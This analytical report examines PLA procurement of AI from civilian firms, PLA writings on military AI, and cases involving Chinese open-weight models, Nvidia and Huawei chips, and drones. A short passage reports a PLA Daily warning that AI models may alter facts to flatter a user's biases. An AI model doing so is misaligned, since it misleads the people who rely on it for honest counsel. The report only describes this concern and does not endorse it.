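The detail in the PLA's requests is evidence that it is pursuing military-civil fusion. Probasco and colleagues were surprised that the PLA described its needs in space, cyber operations and deepfakes so openly, and think it did so partly to reach companies it did not already know. If it had wanted to deal only with its defence conglomerates, it could have sent them the specifications privately.

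Outsiders cannot easily check this study because the requests are no longer online and the researchers left out citations to individual documents due to their sensitivity. By contrast, CSET released the raw award data behind its 2021 study.

### What the records leave out

Secret purchases are the largest gap in the procurement records. In the 2020 collection, a quarter of all records were confidential or secret, and researchers could see little more than their titles. Such records made up 52% of statements of requirements but only 12% of award notices. The difference suggests that buyers often do not announce who won a secret contract, although some requirements never lead to a purchase. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's largest AI programmes are probably classified.

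This gap probably makes civilian participation look greater than it is, because the conglomerates and defence universities are the most likely to have clearance for secret work. A smaller effect works in the other direction. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well in a public tender may later receive contracts by invitation, which do not appear in the data. Such a firm would look like a one-time winner even though it had become a regular supplier.

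Missing prices are a less serious problem. About 27% of the award notices from 2023 and 2024 have no price, including 36% of those for research institutions and 21–22% of those for the other two groups. If each group's unpriced contracts cost as much on average as its priced ones, the research institutions' share of the money would rise from 11% to about 14%, and the nontraditional vendors' share would stay at 26%. The result could be different if buyers tended to withhold the prices of large or sensitive contracts, which would most likely hide money going to the state-owned companies.

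Subcontracting probably hides civilian work, because an award notice names the organization that signed the contract but not its subcontractors. If the Hangzhou company wrote the recognition software for a drone institute's bid, the whole contract would count as the conglomerate's. CASC made 82 AI purchases in 2020, so a conglomerate may buy a good deal from others. But private firms also subcontract work or resell products they did not make. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which supplied "intelligent" sensor equipment to CASC, was mainly an agent for imported instruments, including American and Japanese brands. Its contract shows that a private firm took part, but it is weak evidence of Chinese civilian innovation.

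The records also stop at the award, so they do not show whether the supplier delivered, whether the product worked or whether a unit kept using it. This makes fusion look more successful than it is, because every failed project is still counted as a success. Requests are weaker evidence still, because they come before any award. One purchase can produce several documents and many awards go unpublished, so the fact that there were about three times as many requests as award notices for the same two years does not mean that two out of three requests failed.

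### Whether integrators matter more than the counts suggest

In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, an article in the magazine The Diplomat, Sun (2026) argues that private firms do most of the work of delivering military AI. When a good model is free to download, the firms that can adapt it and install a working system fastest have the advantage, and small IT companies are well suited to this. Sun adds that recent purges removed more than 100 senior officers and disrupted the relationships that established contractors relied on, which helps firms that compete on speed.

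On this argument, prices and contract counts understate what private integrators contribute. A company might charge $170,000 to install an open-weight model that cost its developer millions to train. The contract would look minor in CSET's data, but the PLA would gain far more than the price reflects.

The evidence for the larger claim is weaker. Sun describes CSET's 338 organizations as the winners of AI contracts, but they are only the repeat winners, and Sun does not mention that state-owned companies won most of the money that went to them. A contract award also doesn't prove that anything was delivered. But CSET's data end in December 2024, and Sun is mainly describing 2025, when purchases of systems based on open-weight models accelerated, so the balance between state-owned and other companies may have shifted since.

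Sun's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a private IT company with 266 employees that had clearance for classified projects and had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing such models. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted false documents in a bid. Sun suggests that the pressure to move fast also tempts firms to exaggerate what they can do, and concludes that the volume of contracts is a poor guide to capability. One case is not enough to tell how common this is, but it is a reason to check even a prominent supplier's record of winning contracts.

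### What the records establish about civilian participation

Civilian participation in the PLA's public AI purchases is widespread. Hundreds of private firms and dozens of universities have won contracts, including some for plainly military functions. Some of the 243 nontraditional vendors may be misclassified, but even if a third of them turned out to belong to the state, more than 160 would remain.

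The share won by nontraditional vendors is uncertain, mainly because nobody has classified the 1,222 organizations that won only one award. Nontraditional vendors won 27% of all awards and 19% of their known value if none of those organizations were private, and about 70% and 47% if all of them were. Their share of awards is probably nearer 70%, since many one-time winners are likely to be small private firms. Their share of the money in the public records is below half in either case, and including secret records would probably lower it.

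The records do not show that military-civil fusion caused any of this. There is no comparable count from before 2015, and China's civilian technology industry grew so much in the meantime that the PLA might have bought from it under any policy. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible. The 2021 study states more firmly that fusion was improving the PLA's access to private technology, but its data cover only eight months, which is too short a period to show an improvement.

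The procurement records provide strong evidence that private companies can enter the defence market for small AI projects. They contain almost no evidence either way about major weapons, where the conglomerates have always been strongest and secrecy is greatest.

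## What Chinese military writings and outside assessments say about progress

Chinese officers and military researchers discuss in newspapers and journals whether AI makes PLA units fight better, and foreign analysts address the same question in studies of the PLA's readiness for war. Neither group is neutral, but they agree on several obstacles, most of which are inside the PLA, where commercial suppliers can do little about them.

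### What officers took from AlphaGo

AlphaGo's 2016 victory at Go influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI in command more than any war did. Kania describes a PLA workshop on the victory, as well as high-level seminars and symposiums. One commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. Influential PLA strategists concluded that AI could play an integral part in decision-making in future wars.

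The Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission called for using AI in operational command, planning and decision support. PLA authors also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s American project to build software that would generate courses of action for a commander and predict their results. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow.

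The comparison with Go is limited because Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. A commander sees only part of the enemy's force, and the PLA has little combat experience for a program to learn from. Some PLA writers warned even then that AI was not "all powerful", although Kania also found enthusiasm that she called perhaps irrational. The 2016 discussions are good evidence of what officers hoped AI would do, but they are too old to show what the PLA can do with it now.

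### What PLA researchers were working on by 2025

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, covers more recent writings. It draws on more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The 16 journals include some that PLA bodies publish and others in which PLA researchers often appear. The researchers started with a few journals and added more as they went, and they searched by keyword for articles in outlets such as PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. When they could not get an article's full text, they used its abstract or summary.

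Most of the research was about the kill chain (杀伤链), the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers had written about almost every step, including spotting small objects from drones, classifying enemy radar, tracking ships and guiding missiles. Wang and colleagues still concluded that integration was the key to the PLA's goals.

An article by two members of an air defence brigade describes a system in which commanders no longer match a target with a weapon in advance. Software would receive a live list of targets, compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the strike, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers. It would therefore need current data from sensors and weapons belonging to different services. According to Wang and colleagues, intelligence systems for land, sea, air and other domains still tend to work in isolation. The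 many papers on bandwidth, delays and interference suggest that communications also remain a serious problem. Delays can make better recognition software of little use, because the target may have moved by the time the result reaches the missile battery.

The evidence that the PLA already uses AI varies greatly by task:

| Task | Subjects of research | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses and supplies | Stock management, forecasts of aircraft fuel needs | Local army, navy and air force units |
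| Education and training | Courses, war games, simulation | Many news reports |
| Drone swarms | Flight paths, formations, sharing out targets | A university test in which one operator controlled over 200 drones |
| Faster decisions in combat | Fire planning, air combat command | None found |

Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate many machines. A television report described the swarm test in January 2026, after the period they reviewed. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology ran it, so it does not show that an ordinary unit could control a swarm while an enemy jammed its signals.

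Reported use is most common where the military task resembles a commercial one. An army warehouse can use much the same software as an online retailer, and Wang and colleagues expect fusion to bring further advances from China's automated factories and self-driving vehicles. But this pattern may partly reflect secrecy, because the PLA has good reason to publicize a modern warehouse and hide a working targeting system.

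The articles discuss obstacles fairly frankly. Authors still report a shortage of real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and try to make up for it with synthetic data or algorithms that learn from few examples. They worry about false output from AI models and about "information cocoons", in which officers consider only the options that the software presents. Some also expect an enemy to feed the software fake signals, maps and videos.

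Training is another concern. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must know its limits and establish who is accountable. One group of researchers suggests using AI in major national construction projects and temporarily assigning military personnel to those projects. The PLA would then get experienced users, as well as technology, from the wider economy.

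CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers and other Chinese defence experts were already describing obstacles to military AI.

It is harder to tell how serious the problems are. An engineering paper normally begins with a problem that its authors claim to solve, so they have a reason to make the problem look important and the solution look good. Researchers who want funding have the same incentive, and fear of a rival is a strong argument for a larger budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies that found this fear among military researchers, though it may well be sincere.

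Wang and colleagues note that news reports and opinion pieces in official newspapers stay closer to the Party's positions and may leave out inconvenient weaknesses. An admission of weakness in PLA Daily is therefore usually stronger evidence than the same complaint in a technical journal.

The choice of journals also affects the results. Wang and colleagues found far more studies of weapons than of logistics, but their list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and two journals on electronic warfare, and none devoted to logistics. They consider the list representative because the research in these journals matches the PLA's declared goals, but secret research may have different priorities.

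They thought the AI of late 2025 was well suited to finding and classifying targets but not to many tactical decisions, because it lacked reliable models of how the world works. That judgement may already be out of date, since AI has improved quickly since then. But a more capable model would still need battlefield data and a working connection to the weapons.

### Xi's instructions and the military's response

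On 30 July 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and develop the PLA's network information system. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that the aim was to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one. Xi also called for closer integration of combat capabilities and rigorous testing under combat conditions. These demands are consistent with the problems described in the journals, although a leader might make them of any army.

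Xinhua's English report on the session shows that Xi wanted more military AI, but it omits a passage on civilian support that appears in the Chinese report. In that passage, Xi calls strengthening the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" the necessary route to military modernization, and tells central departments and local governments to give strong support. Military-civil fusion is meant to build this system.

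Within days, China's military unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). The system addresses the same task as the air defence officers' proposal, but its unveiling is not evidence that it works in a large operation or that many units have it.

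In August, *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defence journal, published two articles on AI in command, which are summarized in a Bloomberg report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA should collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce optimal plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. The other article, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

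Both articles describe what the PLA should do, so they are better evidence of its ambitions than of its achievements. They appeared soon after Xi's speech, and a general has an obvious reason to support his priorities. But they differ on whether to help a commander decide or to automate the decision, which is much more ambitious.

### Whether AI can replace commanders

The PLA's official position is that human commanders keep the final say. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, traces this position through more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim used combinations of keywords and found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision or the responsibility for it with a person.

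Most of this increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Its AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share that affirmed the commander's authority rose only from about 5% to 6%. The figures show that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the official position, but they are weak evidence that the newspaper has become much more insistent on it.

PLA Daily justifies the position on professional grounds, arguing that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. The position still allows considerable automation. A person "in the loop" takes part in each decision, while a person "on the loop" supervises the machine and can intervene. Kania pointed out in 2017 that air defence and missile defence on ships were already highly automated. Zhu's call for automated decisions could therefore fit the official line if it covers only limited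 tasks of this kind.

Lim argues that Xi's own actions are testing the PLA's official position that experienced commanders are irreplaceable. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were then gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field.

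Lim sees both the purges and the turn to AI as results of Xi not fully trusting the army's competence. On this account, Xi removes commanders he distrusts and hopes that machines will compensate for them. Kania had earlier suggested that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around persistent problems with its personnel and bureaucracy, which lends this view some support.

However, the purges and the newspaper articles do not show Xi's motive. The PLA's enthusiasm for AI goes back at least to AlphaGo, long before these removals, and Xi could have removed the generals for corruption or disloyalty without considering AI. Wang and colleagues list the use of AI to make up for weak commanders as something to watch for, and do not claim to have found it. Kania saw a reason to expect the opposite, because leaders who dislike delegating to junior officers may also dislike delegating to machines.

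Lim cautions that because PLA Daily is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, its articles show what the institution is willing to endorse, not what officers privately believe. They also cannot show how much authority a commander would have in practice, since an officer with ten seconds to approve the software's only recommendation would have little more than formal control over the decision.

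PLA Daily has also warned that AI models may alter facts to suit a user's biases, Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. This could be particularly harmful after a purge, when staff officers may be reluctant to contradict a superior and the software might otherwise be the only source of disagreement.

### How ready foreign analysts think the PLA is

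*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, assesses the PLA's readiness. The researchers used written sources and interviewed military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with the PLA. They found that China had improved its capabilities and competence in almost every area, but they expect the PLA to show several weaknesses in a major war.

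PLA authors most want AI for dynamic targeting, which means quickly identifying, attacking and assessing targets that planners did not choose in advance. The PLA created standing joint commands during the past decade, but Jones and colleagues think that army, navy and air force officers still need new habits and procedures to fight together. Software that chooses among all their weapons would depend on that cooperation.

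The command system could cause further delays. A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues see a risk of disagreement and confusion in combat. If the two officers argued for an hour over a plan that AI produced in seconds, most of the gain in speed would be lost. Party leaders consider having both officers a strength because it reinforces political control.

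Corruption affects both training and equipment. The CSIS study lists falsified training certificates, evaluation reports and maintenance records as examples of how it might weaken the PLA. Falsified records would also be a problem for AI, because a program trained on invented repair logs will predict breakdowns poorly.

Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance a literature that they think focuses on the PLA's strengths. They also recommend ways for the United States to exploit those weaknesses. Their interviewees have first-hand knowledge, but pilots and sailors who meet Chinese forces on patrol do not see inside PLA command posts or secret exercises. They rightly note that every military, including the American one, would face serious difficulties in a war between major powers.

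Other specialists disagree about how much such weaknesses matter. Heath (2025) argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that the PLA remains focused on keeping the Party in power and has yet to prove that it can turn its weapons into combat power. Tirk (2026) takes the opposite view in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. In *Is China's military as strong as it looks?*, Culver, Czin and Hass (2026) describe the PLA as technologically advanced and highly lethal.

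This disagreement is especially hard to settle for AI. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately quantify how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. Experts told Euronews something similar in June 2026, despite China's public displays of autonomous drones and "robot dogs".

### Findings that hold across both

Chinese and foreign authors agree most clearly that buying technology is not enough. A PLA Daily commentary of 1 October 2026 argues that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command. Jones and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion a month later.

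Chinese and outside sources also agree that the PLA has trouble connecting its parts. This problem appears in the technical journals, Xi's call for integration and the CSIS assessment of joint operations. Corruption is another shared concern, since Xi used the July session to demand better supervision of major projects.

Foreign analysts rely partly on Chinese writings, so their agreement with those writings is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The RAND study, for example, mainly summarizes PLA authors and cannot independently confirm what they say. The evidence is stronger for submarine warfare, where PLA researchers report a shortage of underwater data, the CSIS study calls the field the navy's Achilles' heel, and the PLA has asked suppliers for AI that can pick out submarines in sonar recordings. Researchers, foreign analysts and military buyers have different reasons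 to mention the problem, so it is probably real.

Some claims come only from Chinese sources or only from foreign ones. The reports of AI in PLA warehouses come from Chinese official media, which had a reason to advertise success. The claim that political commissars would slow decisions in wartime comes from foreign analysts, who have not seen the present command system in a major war.

The shared findings imply limits on what military-civil fusion can achieve through purchases alone. The Hangzhou company could give a drone unit better recognition software within months, but it could not supply the combat footage the software needs, connect the drone to another service's missiles, or make officers report honestly when an exercise goes badly.

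## Cases of commercial models, chips and drones in military use

Since 2024, journalists, research groups and a congressional inquiry have published individual cases of Chinese military bodies seeking or using commercial AI products. A case is more specific than a contract count because it usually identifies the product, the buyer and the purpose. But people who cite these cases often go from "the PLA uses this company's model" to "this company works for the PLA", which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence:

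| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The military used a public product | A record or witness of the product running at a military site |
| The military bought from the firm | A contract, invoice or award notice with the maker as seller |
| The military worked with the firm | Joint research, the firm's engineers on site, or a version made for the military |
| The state directed the firm | An order, and some sign that the firm could not refuse |

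Many published cases fall short of all four claims because they rest on a request for proposals, which shows only that a unit wanted the product.

### Chinese models in military tenders

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives released *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report of about 50 pages. The report is mainly about American business. The announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says the inquiry looked at why US companies build Chinese open-weight models into their products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, and made 12 recommendations.

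The committees also collected PLA procurement records that ask for Chinese models by name. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them:

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, adaptable for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen |
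| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with writing medical records, checking them and making clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems | DeepSeek |

The cyber range is the most clearly military item, since the model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, quote the same two phrases from a cyber-range notice that a military unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. The two notices may belong to one project, or one of the dates may be wrong, so they should not count as two independent cases. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

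McFaul and Bresnick of CSET also found requests for other uses. In August 2025, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a third wanted a model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

There is less evidence of actual use. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites a May 2025 Chinese news report in which a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of the aircraft conglomerate AVIC, said that his team was using DeepSeek. He had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. His statement is stronger evidence than a tender because it comes from a user, but it concerns aeronautical research rather than use in a weapon.

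PLA researchers also disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praise its low energy use and think it would suit electronic warfare. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy object that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles, while the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The size comparison is odd, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size. Defence research institutes have also complained of unstable response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions.

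Companies other than DeepSeek and Alibaba are the sellers in most of these cases. Cheung and Lau found that other private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. DeepSeek, the defence ministry and the ordnance group Norinco did not reply when Reuters asked about military uses of AI, according to an October 2025 report carried by The Jerusalem Post. DeepSeek would have reasons to stay silent whether or not it had helped the military, so its silence is weak evidence.

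### The visits to Zhipu

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the developer with the most direct reported contact with the military. According to IANS, the committees found that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

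The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence assessments, this phrase normally means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement.

The bureau had an obvious reason to be interested. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Since the bureau could have downloaded that model, its repeated visits suggest that it wanted something more, such as technical advice or access to an unreleased model.

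This is only an inference, because the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have come to negotiate a contract, to get help with a GLM model a unit already had, or to see a demonstration that had no result. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, citing military ties, which the company denied, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). IANS reports no reply from Zhipu about the visits.

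According to a Bloomberg report that Seyfferth (2026) summarizes on the German website Dr. Web, four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, considers close to Chinese intelligence. These research contacts do not establish what the company does for the PLA now.

Taken together, these findings make it plausible that Zhipu works with the PLA. They do not show that the PLA directs it.

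### Why military use does not show that the maker cooperated

A military unit can install an open-weight model without contacting its developer. Someone downloads the files from a public website and copies them to servers that have no internet connection. A contractor may then adapt the model to military documents and build a search tool around it. The developer receives no payment and sees no queries, so it may never learn that the unit has its model. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model as they like, including for cyberattacks.

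Using a model does not by itself prove cooperation with its developer, as the House inquiry into American companies illustrates. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor made a commercial agreement with one.

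Chinese defence researchers have obtained American models in the same way. According to a 2025 Jamestown Foundation summary, they adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, into ChatBIT, a system for intelligence and situational analysis. This is not evidence that Meta helped them, just as a PLA tender that names Qwen is not evidence that Alibaba helped the PLA.

Several kinds of further evidence would show more than use:

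- an award notice, contract or invoice with the developer or its subsidiary as seller
- a version of the model on a military network that the developer never released to the public
- support records for a military customer, or the developer's engineers working at a military site
- papers or patents with authors from both the company and a military unit
- an official's order to the company, ideally with a record of what happened when the company objected

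The first item would prove a purchase, the next three would point to joint work, and only an order would prove that the company was directed to do the work. All of this evidence is hard to obtain, and its absence does not clear a company, because the PLA could download a model and also pay the developer for help.

Open-weight models also make it harder to judge whether military-civil fusion works. Much of the policy exists to get civilian technology past the barriers around the defence market, but military units can avoid most of those barriers by downloading a model for free. A DeepSeek model on a PLA server is a case of spin-on, the military use of civilian technology, but it is poor evidence that the policy works because the unit could have obtained the model anyway.

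### Nvidia chips in military-linked laboratories

Chips leave a clearer trail than open-weight models because someone has to sell or rent out each one. For Reuters, Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. The most important ones concern two of the Seven Sons of National Defence:

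| Buyer | What it obtained | Price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, management school | Two H200 chips | 874,700 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, cybersecurity school | Two seven-month rentals of a server with eight H200s | 441,700 and 441,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, another institute | Computing on at least 24 A100 chips | 375,000 |
| Beihang University | Four A800 chips | 489,000 |

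Northwestern Polytechnical University does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. Its management school bought the two H200 chips, so that purchase is weak evidence of military work. The rentals are more relevant. The cybersecurity school wanted to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The other institute wanted to simulate structures and fluid flow, which engineers do for aircraft and missiles but also for bridges and pumps.

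One seven-month rental of eight H200s cost about as much as buying a single chip, which is why a laboratory might rent. If the server ran without a break, Northwestern Polytechnical paid around 11 yuan per chip-hour. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences had access to the older H800 at 10 yuan per chip-hour, so Northwestern Polytechnical does not seem to have paid much extra for being blacklisted.

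Civilian universities also bought restricted chips. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September, and Wuhan University of Technology bought an H100 server and four A100s. The defence universities may therefore be using the same grey market as civilian universities, without a special military channel.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has military ties, bought the two H200s from a little-known Chinese company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, not from Nvidia. The records contain little information about where the chips came from. Nvidia, the university and the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not respond to Baptista. The purchase is not evidence that Nvidia worked with the PLA.

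PLA units have also sought these chips directly. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announces a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a particular chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These figures count records, not chips or completed sales, and WireScreen also found failed tenders.

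In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit sought servers with A100-class chips and was unusually specific about their purpose, requiring them to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. The PLA's logistics force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20 million yuan contract for rented machine time, which lets the military run its jobs in a civilian data centre without owning the hardware.

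WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it benefits when people believe that buyers are hard to trace. But it published detailed counts and does not claim that Nvidia or other American firms knew of the transactions.

McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA does not need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns. In one request, from May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Such modelling can help designers predict how visible an aircraft is to radar or heat-seeking missiles.

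The requests are strong evidence against the claim that the PLA does not want American chips. Whether it needs them depends on what it could do with Chinese chips. McFaul and Bresnick say their data cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

### Huawei's alternative

Huawei's Ascend series is the main domestic alternative. Many of the procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require Chinese technology. Cheung and Lau report that Shanxi 100 Trust, the IT company that the PLA banned from bidding in February 2026, builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. It has sold AI hardware to the PLA and the space conglomerate CASC.

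The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters checked part of this evidence by searching procurement notices and patents. Reuters found PLA affiliates both seeking and using Huawei chips, but could not verify every tender that Jamestown's researchers had seen. Huawei declined to comment on military deployment. The records support the claim that PLA affiliates use Huawei's products, but a sale by 100 Trust does not show that Huawei itself worked with the buyer, because many suppliers install Huawei hardware for ordinary customers.

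Chinese and American hardware can also be hard to separate. WireScreen found that military buyers often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from the Chinese brands Sugon or Inspur. Counting such purchases as domestic because of the brand would overstate the PLA's independence from American chips.

Huawei's chips are good enough for serious work, and McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that Zhipu trains its models on them. Supply is a bigger problem than quality. The research group Epoch AI noted in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones are less energy-efficient. That could explain why military buyers ask for both companies' chips. A unit that values security might insist on Huawei's Ascend chips, while a laboratory that needs results quickly might take whatever a dealer can deliver.

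### Civilian drones

In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, Seth Hosford examines what China's civilian drone makers and research institutes are developing and which of this work might later strengthen the armed forces, rather than starting from a military purchase. His sources include scientific and technical publications, and one of the documents he discusses refers to a Chinese patent.

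Batteries are Hosford's most developed example. A battery that stores more energy at the same weight lets a drone fly farther or carry more. He points to China's large lead in battery production and to a May 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* on a possible way to make lithium-sulfur batteries work. He also sees progress in data links, stealth coatings and protection against spoofing (feeding a drone false navigation signals).

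This method can give an early warning, because research is published years before a weapon is built. It also produces many false alarms, since most new battery designs never reach production and those that do may go mainly into cars and phones. Hosford writes of "potential tributary routes" for technology that may contribute to military capabilities. That wording is appropriate, because a patent or a paper does not show that the military even used the product.

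Procurement records are firmer evidence for drones. McFaul and Bresnick have seen PLA requests for drones made by DJI, the world's leading maker of consumer drones, and for robot dogs made by Unitree. These requests do not prove that DJI sold to the PLA, because any dealer can supply a consumer drone. JOUAV, another drone maker, has won PLA contracts itself.

The House Homeland Security Committee notes that American federal agencies, police departments and farmers came to rely on DJI's drones. A manufacturer that openly objects to military use may still be unable to prevent it. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones.

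### How strong the commercial sector is

Fusion can supply the PLA only with what Chinese companies can make, which as of December 2026 includes very good AI models. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A PLA unit with a downloaded model therefore has roughly the AI capability that an American office worker had three months earlier.

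Different Chinese developers have also led at different times. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June.

The House committees argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity, citing evidence that Zhipu's model matched Mythos Preview, a restricted American model, in September 2026. Mythos Preview was then five months old, so the comparison implies a lag of about five months. The committees' argument about access is stronger. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, while Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release.

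China's computing capacity lags much further. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American computing power, which put it two years behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that the overall gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. Both men's companies would benefit from more chips, so they have some reason to stress the shortage.

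The combination favours military uses that need little computing power. A headquarters can run a downloaded model on a single server to translate documents or write code. It is much harder to run thousands of AI agents at once, or to train a large model on military data from scratch, when commercial developers are competing for the same scarce chips. American models may also have improved Chinese ones. McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that leading Chinese laboratories trained their models on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. If distillation has been important to their progress, the civilian sector's strength depends partly on continued access to foreign models.

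### How far single cases can be trusted

People publish cases because they are striking. The House chairmen wanted tighter rules on Chinese AI, and their most alarming records were the most likely to get attention. IANS put the cyber range tender in its headline and the medical records tender later in the article, although both specified DeepSeek. A reader who sees only the headlines will overestimate how much of the PLA's interest in these models is in offensive uses.

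Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that they say posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, fewer than one notice in 10,000 involved DeepSeek. The daily figure may be too high, since CSET's collection from 2020 implies far fewer notices, but even at the lower rate the share would be around one in a thousand. Public cases also undercount military use, because the most sensitive uses are kept secret.

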